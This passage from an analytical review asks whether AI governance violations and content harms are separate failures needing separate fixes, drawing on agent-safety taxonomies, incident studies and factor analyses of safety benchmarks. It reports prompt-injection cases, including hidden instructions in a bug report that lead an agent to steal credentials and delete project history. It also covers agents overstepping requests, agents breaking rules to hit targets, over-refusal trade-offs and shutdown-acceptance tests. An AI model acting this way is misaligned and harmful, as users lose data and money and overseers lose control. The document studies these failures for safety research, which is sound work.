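That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the −0.2 comes from 50 content harms in 1,000 runs without the permission check and 48 in another 1,000 runs with it. The 95 percent confidence interval then extends from a fall of about 2.1 points to a rise of about 1.7, so the check might be preventing two fifths of content harms or increasing them by a third. With 20,000 runs in each group and the same rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.4 points either side of the estimate. Sternberg complains that researchers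 seldom appreciate that a test can find no significant effect only because there were too few data. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the true one is probably smaller.

One safeguard can also affect both problems while the other affects only one. The permission check might reduce content harms considerably, because an assistant that cannot open the wrong patient's record cannot take a dose from it, while the guard model does nothing about access. In lecture slides on design, Van Eikema Hommes (2010) calls a system uncoupled if each adjustment affects only its own requirement, decoupled if the side effects run in one direction only, and coupled if they run in both. A decoupled system like this one is still manageable, because the company can set the permission check first and then adjust the guard model to deal with the content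 harms that remain.

Some side effects are harmful, and those cells would be positive. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys such "unintended interactions" in machine learning. For example, adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but can make it easier to work out whose data it was trained on. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) formalises the same kind of table for language models. It represents a model M by a list of risks, R(M) = [r₁, …, rₙ], applies a defence aimed at one risk, and compares every other risk before and after. In 77.1 percent of its 166 comparisons, a risk that the defence did not target changed significantly, usually for the worse. The risks it measures are harmful content, bias and privacy leaks rather than unauthorised tool calls, so its results are a reason to fill in the off-diagonal cells but not a guide to their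 values.

Adding up the rows also does not reliably predict what two mitigations will do together. *Amulet* (2025), which describes software for testing such interactions, distinguishes a defence's effects on other risks from conflicts between defences. The guard model might work less well once the permission check is on, for instance if blocked calls lead the assistant to guess at doses in a form the guard model has not seen. A third row with both mitigations on would show this.

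### Associated failures with different fixes

We can learn little about how to remedy two failures from the fact that they are correlated. For example, in 1,000 invented runs of the same assistant, 80 contain only a governance violation, 30 only a content harm, 20 both and 870 neither.

| | Content harm | No content harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance violation | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No governance violation | 30 | 870 | 900 |
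| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In runs with a governance violation, the odds of a content harm are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In the other runs they are 30 to 870, or about 0.034. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

(20 × 870) / (80 × 30) = 7.25

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. Here 20 runs had both failures, clearly more than the about 5 expected by chance.

One possible reason is that some requests are confusing. Suppose 200 of the runs involve confusing requests, and 100 of these contain a governance violation while 40 contain a content harm. If the two failures are independent within this group, half of the 40 runs with a content harm will also contain a governance violation, so 20 runs will contain both. Suppose the other 800 runs contain no governance violations and 10 content harms. Together, the two groups reproduce every number in the table. In this example,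 neither failure causes the other, and the whole association comes from the mix of requests.

Now the company adds a permission check that blocks every forbidden call and changes nothing else. Governance violations fall from 100 runs to none, but 50 runs still contain a content harm. The two kinds of failure were associated and shared a cause, but the check removed only the governance violations.

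Another explanation fits the same table. In the 20 runs with both failures, the assistant might have taken the dose from the record it was not allowed to open. Blocking the call could then also prevent up to 20 content harms, leaving as few as 30. The odds ratio is 7.25 under both explanations, so the company can't use it to choose between them. It could test them by adding the check and counting the content harms again.

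These runs also come from one system, so they cannot show whether the two failures are correlated across models. Confusing requests could make the failures occur together within every model even if the models with the most governance violations did not have the most content harms.

### Unrelated failures with one fix

Unrelated failures can also share a fix. If the totals stay at 100 and 50 but only 5 runs contain both failures, the odds ratio is exactly 1. Switching the assistant off would still eliminate both kinds of failure. The row for this fix in the mitigation table would have the largest possible reduction in each column, but it would not be evidence either way about whether the failures have anything in common.

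Sternberg wants manipulations that change how parts of a process work without turning it into a different process. This is a reason to set aside cases where the assistant is switched off, since they leave no process to study. Milder cases are harder to spot. A model that refuses most requests will write less dangerous text and make fewer forbidden calls, and so will one that has become worse at its job. Readers of a mitigation table therefore also need to know the share of harmless tasks that the system still completes.

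Some shared fixes do leave the system useful. A nurse who checks every tool call and reply before it takes effect could catch both wrong doses and access to forbidden records, though this would be expensive. Catching both with the same check would not prove that they have the same cause or make them one problem, but it would weaken the practical case that each needs its own mitigation.

### What the full claim needs

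The full claim is that governance violations and content harms are distinct kinds of failure and that each needs its own mitigation. The second part can be true even if the failures are correlated and share causes. It depends on premises 1, 5 and 6 below, while premises 2, 3 and 4 concern whether the failures differ in more than definition. Each premise from 2 onwards needs to be checked separately for dangerous output and false output, because it may hold for one but not the other.

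1. People can sort most failures into the two classes consistently, without first finding out which mitigation works.
2. Across a large set of models, the rate of one failure is a poor guide to the rate of the other, even when researchers measure both in text and both in tool calls.
3. In the same model, some change raises or lowers governance violations while leaving content harms nearly constant, and some other change does the reverse.
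4. The causes that affect only one kind of failure account for much more of it than the causes they share.
5. A mitigation aimed at one failure greatly reduces that failure and has little effect on the other, with enough runs to show that the effect is small and with the system still doing its ordinary work.
6. No single affordable mitigation reduces both failures so far that a dedicated one for each would add little.

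## How published taxonomies divide failures

The first premise is that people can consistently sort most failures into governance violations and content harms. Researchers who classify AI failures have loosely tested this for years, though mostly without intending to. Several of their schemes come close to this division, but none draws it in quite the same place, and some of the categories that annotators apply most reliably include both kinds of failure.

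### ATBench's three axes

The closest match is *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 records of agent runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. Each record contains the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's replies. The language model Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the runs following a plan. The benchmark tests whether other models can identify and diagnose the unsafe runs. Each unsafe run has one label on each of three axes: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed.

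The taxonomy lists eight risk sources. Two are in the user's input: a harmful request or jailbreak, and malicious instructions hidden in an otherwise harmless prompt. Two are in what the agent reads, which may contain a prompt injection or just be unreliable. Three are in the tools, which may have a poisoned description, behave maliciously or return corrupted results. The last is a failure of the model itself, such as a hallucination.

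The ten kinds of harm concern privacy, money, computer security, physical health, psychological wellbeing, reputation, the information environment, public services, fairness, and lost function or opportunity.

Between source and harm comes the failure mode, of which there are 14. Nine are behavioural. The other five are failures of output content, in which "the agent's textual output itself directly constitutes the risk" and no tool is involved. This looks very like the division between governance violations and content harms, but the line runs between actions and text. The two-way test, which asks whether a permission or a correction would remove the failure, sorts the 14 modes differently:

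| Result of the two-way test | Behavioural modes | Output-content modes |
|---|---|---|
| Governance violation | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action; misuse of a tool in a particular context; procedural deviation or inaction | None |
| Content harm | None | Harmful or offensive content; instructions for harmful or illegal activity; malicious programs; inaccurate or unverified information |
| Both | None | Unauthorised disclosure of information |
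| Depends on the case | Flawed planning; wrong tool parameters; choice of a malicious tool; failure to validate a tool's results; insecure interaction | None |
| Neither | Inefficient or wasteful execution | None |

Only half of the modes fit clearly under either content harm or governance violation. Wrong tool parameters could mean a wrong dose in a permitted prescription order, which is a content harm, or a payment above the agent's limit, which is a governance violation. Flawed planning happens earlier and can lead to either. Clicking a phishing link is careless, but it is a governance violation only if a rule forbids it. Waste is neither kind of failure unless the agent had a budget.

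Unauthorised disclosure is the hardest failure to classify, because leaking a diagnosis is both a governance violation and a content harm. Li, Luo and colleagues class disclosure as output content, since the agent reveals the information in words, but they also give privacy breaches as an example of tool misuse, which they class as behavioural. Typing a diagnosis to a stranger could therefore count as a content failure, and emailing the stranger the same record as a behavioural one, although the agent lacked the same permission in both cases.

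Annotators found the failure-mode axis the hardest to label. When three graduate students labelled 50 of the unsafe runs, their labels matched the benchmark's 84.7 percent of the time for risk source and for harm, but 67.3 percent for failure mode. Five reviewers had earlier checked all 1,000 runs. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on 5, but corrected 165 finer labels across 129 runs, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. People seem to agree much more readily on whether a run is unsafe than on how to classify what went wrong.

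These figures are less damaging to the premise than they look. They cover all 14 modes, so the disagreements could lie mostly within a family, for instance between flawed planning and procedural deviation. The relevant figure is how often annotators confuse a behavioural failure with a failure of content, which an overall match rate doesn't measure.

Allowing only one label per axis also hides when a run has a second failure. In the paper's opening example, a prompt injection leads an agent to skip a verification step and post an unverified summary to Discord, a chat platform. Skipping the step fits the label "procedural deviation", and posting the summary fits "unverified information". Annotators had to pick whichever was more central to the chain of causes. Li, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss valid secondary labels. The rule keeps scoring simple, but it omits the second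 labels that would show whether the two kinds of failure occur together.

Even with several labels per run, the benchmark couldn't show how often particular sources, failure modes and harms occur together in practice, because its developers chose the mix. Their software picked a source, a failure mode and a harm, then generated a run to match. They call the three axes orthogonal, meaning that each describes a different aspect of a run. Sources, failures and harms may still be statistically related in deployed agents.

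Models did far worse than the students. GPT-5.4, which now has successors, scored 76.7 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms when it only had to spot unsafe runs, but it named the right failure mode in 13.5 percent of them. The best result was 16.5 percent, from a guard model called AgentDoG. In one run, the agent had chosen a malicious tool. All four models compared classified the run as unsafe, but they used broader labels such as over-privileged action. If a company had used models of this generation to sort its incident logs and then chosen mitigations by category, it would often have chosen the wrong ones.

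### Schemes built on other principles

Other taxonomies cover one class and barely mention the other. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies and sorts harms into five groups: harms before deployment (such as badly paid annotation work), harms from direct output, misuse, effects on society, and effects in particular applications such as education. It calls this a development-timeline taxonomy, though most of the groups describe consequences. Within direct output, it separates harmful content from poor reliability, which is roughly the difference between dangerous and false output. It has no group for actions that a system had no permission to take. The review covers only text-based models, so this omission reflects its scope and isn't a finding.

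*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite gap. It reviews 50 papers on the security of agents that act with a user's privileges and classifies them along six dimensions: the type of failure, the phase of software development, the trust boundary, the capability at risk, the point where a control acts and the strength of the evidence. A trust boundary is a place where information or authority passes between parts of a system that should not fully trust each other, such as from a web page to the model or from the model to the command line.

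Their opening example shows why the boundary matters. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outsider and deletes the project's history. The log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls, because the agent had the developer's full privileges throughout. Naming the failure doesn't settle where to fix it, since a control could act where the text enters, where the agent requests the credentials or where data leaves the machine.

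Chen, Wang and colleagues list nine classes of failure, including memory poisoning, privilege escalation and weak revocation of permissions. The classes overlap. For example, a compromised plugin can carry a prompt injection that leads to privilege escalation. Nearly all the classes concern authority, and none is specifically for false output. The review excluded papers on hallucination that had no security implications and papers on jailbreaks of models without tools.

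These two reviews of neighbouring subjects have almost entirely different lists, mainly because they cover different literature. This is some evidence that researchers treat the subjects as different fields, but very little evidence about the failures themselves.

A taxonomy that sorts failures by cause can put governance violations and content harms in the same category. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user intends the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. In a mistake, it causes harm without knowing. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, no one of which is at fault. A malicious user can ask for malware, which is a content harm, or for somebody else's bank statements, which is a governance violation. A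 mistake can likewise be a wrong dose or the opening of a wrong record.

The common split between security and safety is closer to the distinction between governance violations and content harms. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) use it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a risk framework for organisations that deploy agents. Their four security hazards concern data, applications, infrastructure, and identity and access. Their five safety hazards are illegal activities (including weapons work), hateful content, inappropriate content, danger to users and wrong information. The framework thus treats unauthorised access as a security hazard and most dangerous or false output as a safety hazard.

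However, the two lists overlap in individual cases. Fraud by an agent is a safety hazard in this scheme, even though it may consist of unauthorised payments. The category of danger to users covers both inaccurate information and harmful actions. Khoo and colleagues count prompt injection through a malicious website under every hazard on both lists. They describe the split as a heuristic for finding risks and warn against treating it as "a rigid taxonomic principle", which seems right.

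Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agents also separates security from safety, with incorrect permissions under security and hallucinations under safety. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, derived its categories from threat modelling. The categories therefore describe failures the team anticipated rather than observed.

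OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gave "excessive agency" and "misinformation" separate entries in its 2025 list for language model applications. Its list for agents, released in December 2025, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse but has no separate entry for false output.

### What coding real incidents showed

Two research teams have applied their categories to reported incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, used 499 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups harmed, up to two harms and every contributing failure. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they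 agreed. The team reports no agreement statistic. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case.

The most common failure was malicious use by people, in 198 incidents. Much of it involved deepfakes, such as impersonations of executives and fabricated sexual images. Problems with how training data was collected came next (86), followed by the use of AI where people expected human work (80), and then hallucination (56). Safety guardrails failed in 13 incidents.

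None of the study's 14 failure modes is an action beyond the system's permissions. Most of the systems involved produced text, images, video or audio, so there were probably few such actions to record. The databases also depend on what journalists and the public notice, and a deepfake of a politician attracts more attention than an assistant that opens a file without permission. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often governance violations accompany content harms.

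It is more useful for judging how often an incident involves several failures. The counts for the 14 modes total 557 labels. If every incident received at least one label, at most 58 incidents (about 12 percent) had more than one. The counts for harms total 802. With one or two harms per incident, about 303 incidents (three in five) had two. A typical incident had one identifiable failure but more than one kind of harm, which suggests that failures are easier to separate than their consequences. However, the coders looked for the failures closest to the harm and may have left out earlier ones.

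When failures combined, fixing one might have been enough to prevent the harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues gave two labels to several incidents in which court filings cited invented legal cases: hallucination, because the system made up the cases, and improper use, because the person filing them had not checked. They judge that the harm required both failures, so a lawyer who looked up the citations would have prevented it without making the model any more truthful.

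Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving agents, drawn from the same two databases as they stood in June 2026. Their definition of an agent was broad enough to include Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. Their 12 failure modes describe what broke down between the agent and the people around it, such as users' ability to see what it was doing, stop it, or undo the result. An incident could have several labels, and the total was 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

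Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents, and the paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and p_e is the share expected if they had assigned labels at random at the same rates. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the 12 modes it ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

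The most frequent mode was boundary violation, in which an agent reaches further or does more than the user asked. It occurred in 261 incidents, 38 percent of the total, and coders agreed on the label with a kappa of 0.89. Two coders who each applied the label at random to 38 percent of incidents would agree about 53 percent of the time, so a kappa of 0.89 corresponds to agreement on roughly 95 percent of incidents. This is good evidence that people can recognise overstepping.

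But a boundary violation in this sense is not quite the same as a governance violation. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, which is plainly a governance violation. In another, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The tool had permission to edit the photograph, and the fault seems to lie mainly in the picture it produced.

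Another mode, errors that nobody noticed in time, also had high agreement (0.80) and mixes the classes more thoroughly. It includes a consultancy report with invented references, which is a false output. It also includes a coding agent that wrote an access check backwards, so more than 170 applications shipped admitting the people they should have blocked. Coders can evidently apply categories consistently even when they ignore the division between permissions and content. High agreement shows that a category is usable, but several incompatible sets of categories can be usable.

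### Failures that neither class covers

Some failures fit neither class well, and teams of agents provide the clearest example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

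The two goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people. That alone brings the average to $1,445. Every agent or team had to decide how many missed cases to accept to limit spending.

In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Newer Claude models are now in use.

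Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it would miss patients. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points above teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a fix. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because this is a statistical association based on a language model's reading of the transcripts, and it was weaker in the news task.

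The two-way test doesn't handle this case well. It isn't a governance violation, because the coders mostly kept to their assigned parts, and giving them more permissions without changing what they did would not have saved any patients. One could call it a content harm, because the program wrongly decided to discharge a patient with sepsis, but that label places the fault in the program's output, when the trouble was that nobody had taken charge of the whole program.

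Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. This gave one agent more authority, whereas a permission check limits what an agent can do. A filter on the agents' messages would have had nothing obvious to block.

Coordination gets harder when the agents belong to different organisations. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, for example, but not for a supplier's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by who can govern them. One organisation may control every agent, several may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority.

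Coordination failures probably need their own class. Governance violations and content harms can still be separate problems, because the argument for separating them assumes only that people can sort most failures. But a company with a good permission check and a good content filter could still deploy the sepsis program.

### Categories made for a purpose

A sceptic could object that a taxonomy reflects its makers' purposes and so cannot show that failures differ in their causes or remedies. A lot of evidence supports this objection. Wang, Zhu and colleagues wanted to help designers give users more control, and they split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. Reid and colleagues sort failures by who can act because they are writing partly for policymakers. The two incident studies used the same databases, but overstepping a request is the most common failure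 in one and has no category in the other.

The taxonomies are also not independent of one another. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues started from two earlier lists of harms and one of failures, then revised them as they read the incidents. An appendix to the preprint of their study describes 14 earlier taxonomies, eight of which drew at least partly on reviews of existing literature. When taxonomies agree, it may be partly because their makers read the same papers.

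The objection is strongest against claims about causes. The preprint repeatedly said that failures had "precipitated" harms. In the published version, the researchers changed much of this wording to "associated with" and added that their analysis is "strictly correlative". An incident report rarely contains enough information to establish what would have happened without a given failure.

Taxonomies still have some value here despite this objection, because the premise about sorting is about how people judge failures, not what causes them. The coders who agreed on boundary violations didn't need to know what would have prevented each one. People seem to sort failures reliably when an agent clearly oversteps a request, and probably also when a model states a plain falsehood. They are much less reliable with leaked information, wrong values in permitted tool calls and coordination failures.

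A direct test would take fairly little work. Annotators would read a mix of failures, including forbidden advice given in text and wrong doses entered through permitted tools, and answer two separate questions about each: whether the system exceeded a permission, and whether what it produced was false or dangerous. The researchers would then report agreement between annotators (kappa) on each question. None of these studies included such a test, but the 497 unsafe runs in *ATBench* are public and would be a reasonable place to start.

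## Whether models that do well on one do well on the other

The second premise is that a model's rate of governance violations poorly predicts its rate of content harms. Three studies from 2026 compared models on several safety measures, and their results seem to conflict. One found a single factor behind most of the differences between models, another found three, and the third found none. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things, and governance violations were a small part of what they measured.

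### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, then look for a small number of unmeasured quantities, called factors, that would explain those correlations. In the classic example, pupils who do well in French exams tend to do well in maths exams, and psychologists attribute part of this to a general factor, g.

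A test's loading on a factor is, in the simplest case, the correlation between the test and the factor. If one factor explains everything that two tests have in common, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.45. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread in models' scores) that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for the first test and 25 percent for the second.

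Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis, but a principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including noise peculiar to one test, while factors account only for variation that tests share. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains this difference and applies both methods to benchmarks of economic capability.

Even random scores produce some correlations, so researchers usually decide how many factors to keep with parallel analysis. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it accounts for, in units of one test's variance. Researchers generate many tables of random scores, each the same size as the real table, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95 percent of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91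 against 1.57, so only the first factor met the criterion.

A factor describes how a given group of models differs on a given set of tests. If all the models show a failure at the same rate, that failure produces no factor, however serious it is.

### One factor, three factors and none

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from flattery to power-seeking. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on a scale of 1 to 5, and the models' averages ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Most of the companies in the study, including Mistral and Anthropic, have since released newer models.

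Correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3 percent were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2 percent of the variance and the second only 7.8 percent. Parallel analysis retained only the first, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34. Petrova and Burden call this component a general alignment factor and compare it to g, the general factor of intelligence. Only self-preservation, which tests whether a model accepts being shut down, loaded negatively. Its loading was −0.113, so it is better described as unrelated to the factor than as opposed to it.

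Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used eight existing benchmarks and 134 models. They began by estimating each model's ability on each benchmark. The probability that model *m* gives the response that item *j* rewards is

P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. This gave eight abilities per model, and the factor analysis used those.

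One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. Only the three-factor model passed the conventional threshold of 0.95 on a common index of fit. The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but with truthfulness at only 0.01. The method allowed factors to correlate, so it did not force the second correlation to be near zero. A different version of parallel analysis kept two factors, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

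Wang, Han and colleagues found that scores on three agent benchmarks were less closely related in their 18 models from 2024 and 2025, with a median correlation of 0.22. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of agent runs. InjecAgent plants instructions in tool results and checks whether the agent obeys them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

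A principal component analysis of these three scores and two knowledge tests retained no factor, but the result was close. With ranked scores, the first component explained 40.8 percent of the variance, an eigenvalue of about 2.04, just below the 2.18 threshold set by parallel analysis. Using the scores themselves raises the share to 48.7 percent, an eigenvalue of about 2.4, which would probably have passed. The component would still not be a general safety factor, because AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction from the other four measures.

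| Study | Models | What it scored | Factors kept | Governance violations among the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours in conversation | One | Instruction hierarchy, tool-use safety; in part privacy, autonomy and power-seeking |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight text benchmarks | At least two, probably three | Almost none |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | 18 | Three agent benchmarks | None | Obeying injected instructions (InjecAgent) |

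### What the scores cover

Petrova and Burden's study comes closest to covering both classes. Two of its behaviours are mainly about permissions: instruction hierarchy, which is whether a model respects the right order of precedence among instructions, and tool-use safety. Harmful content and honesty correspond to dangerous and false output. Multiplying their loadings gives the correlations that the general factor alone would produce:

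| | Harmful content (loading 0.663) | Honesty (loading 0.873) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy (loading 0.428) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Tool-use safety (loading 0.578) | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The same calculation gives 0.58 for harmful content and honesty. So the general factor seems to link governance violations to content harms, but less closely than it links the two content harms to each other.

This difference may not be real. A behaviour can have a low loading because the study had few scenarios for it, or because nearly every model scored close to the maximum, as happened with harmful content. Other behaviours that partly concern permissions have higher loadings, including power-seeking (0.737) and knowing when to act and when to ask (0.820). If these count as governance violations, most of the difference disappears. On balance, the study is moderate evidence against the second premise.

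The eight benchmarks provide almost no evidence on whether models that avoid content harms also avoid governance violations, because the models only answered questions and had no tools or permissions to misuse. They are more useful for checking whether models that avoid dangerous output also avoid false output. The correlation between a model's strictness about harmful requests and its truthfulness was 0.01, which suggests that one does not predict the other. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in AHB, which disguises them in literary and other humanistic styles, even tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (a correlation of −0.56).

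Among the three agent benchmarks, only InjecAgent measures governance violations. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises a failure, not whether it commits one. AgentHarm comes closest to measuring content harms, even though the model causes the harm through tools, because the user wants the harm done and most of the tasks would be unacceptable even with extra permission.

### InjecAgent against AgentHarm

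The scores on these two benchmarks can look like opposites. In this selection from the 18 models, higher scores are safer and rank 1 is the safest:

| Model | AgentHarm safety (rank) | InjecAgent robustness (rank) | Difference in rank, d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1) | 0.32 (17) | −16 | 256 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 (16) | 0.89 (4) | 12 | 144 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 (5) | 0.88 (5) | 0 | 0 |
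| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 (15) | 0.34 (16) | −1 | 1 |

A company that chose between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini on one benchmark would reverse its choice on the other. Nova-Lite did well on both, though, and Mistral-Nemo badly on both. Over all 18 models, the squared differences add up to 1,199, and the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 1,199) / (18 × 323) ≈ −0.24

Wang, Han and colleagues report −0.33 with one more model included. Leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.51 to −0.23.

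A correlation of −0.24 is weak evidence of a trade-off. By the paper's calculation, a study of 18 models has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.62. Removing Llama-3.1-8B alone changes the correlation to about −0.13, and that model's InjecAgent score is particularly uncertain. Its score of 0.32 is based on only the 116 of its 300 responses that were valid. The score would be 0.74 if every invalid response were counted as safe and 0.12 if every one were counted as a successful attack.

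AgentHarm's safety score also rises when a model is unable to do the tasks, because the score is one minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent completed. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B may have come first on AgentHarm partly because it could not do the tasks. It scored 30 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, where guessing would get 25 percent. Refusing matters too, since AgentHarm safety scores correlated at 0.69 with a separate measure of how often each model refused.

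InjecAgent is also limited to violations that an attacker causes. A model could be good at ignoring an attacker's instructions and still do more than its user's instructions allow.

The same study also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden questions, with three jailbreaks. After adjustment for the knowledge tests, resistance to these jailbreaks correlated at +0.72 with AgentHarm safety but at only +0.21 with InjecAgent robustness. Models thus seem fairly consistent in whether they comply with harmful requests across text and tool calls, while two different failures in tool calls are weakly related at best. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the type of failure matters more than whether it occurs in text or tool calls.

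This comparison is the best evidence here for the second premise, but it is limited. The 95 percent interval for the +0.72 runs from +0.17 to +0.97, and OpenAI models graded both tests. The comparison also lacks a measure of governance violations in text, such as forbidden advice.

Tests of newer models leave this question open. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four agent benchmarks ranked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have successors. The four rankings agreed less than unrelated rankings do on average. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.10, while identical rankings score 1 and four unrelated ones average 0.25.

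However, two of the four benchmarks contribute little to that figure. On InjecAgent, ten of the models never followed an injected instruction, so the benchmark could not rank them. On AgentDojo, which also tests prompt injection, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers attribute this to highly capable agents following every instruction, including injected ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the InjecAgent results, where the same three models followed no injected instructions, and the AgentDojo scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

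The other two benchmarks make a better comparison. AgentHarm tests compliance with harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a performance target, which is often a governance violation. Across the 11 models with published scores on both, the rank correlation is about +0.31. It falls to about +0.08 without Grok 4.20, which had the worst score on each.

### Different behaviours under similar names

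The number of factors a study finds depends largely on which behaviours it tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed responses to a single benchmark of harmful requests, found one dominant factor and described safety as unidimensional. But a test of only harmful requests cannot reveal a separate factor for permissions or truthfulness.

The two larger studies also measure different kinds of truthfulness. Petrova and Burden's honesty scenarios put a model under pressure to make a claim despite having evidence that it is wrong. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which it might do only because it lacks the correct information. A model could resist the pressure and still repeat the myth that sugar makes children hyperactive.

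The two studies also treat over-refusal differently. Petrova and Burden gave top marks only to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, which combines caution and usefulness in one score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored them separately and found a trade-off: ability on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on one that rewards answering harmless requests. However, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones.

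### The effect of the scorer

Petrova and Burden used one judge model for all 37 behaviours. This could make unrelated behaviours look related if the judge's score for each behaviour depended partly on how good or bad the response seemed overall. A judge that was equally strict with every model would lower all their scores without changing the correlations.

Their validation is partly reassuring. Across 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score and showed almost no bias towards other Claude models. But when the researchers asked which faults each response had, the judge's choices barely matched those of the human majority (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). The judge may have agreed with people on scores but not on faults because it scored by general impression, or because the lists of faults were ambiguous, as the researchers suggest. Repeating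 the factor analysis with a different judge for each behaviour would help to distinguish these explanations.

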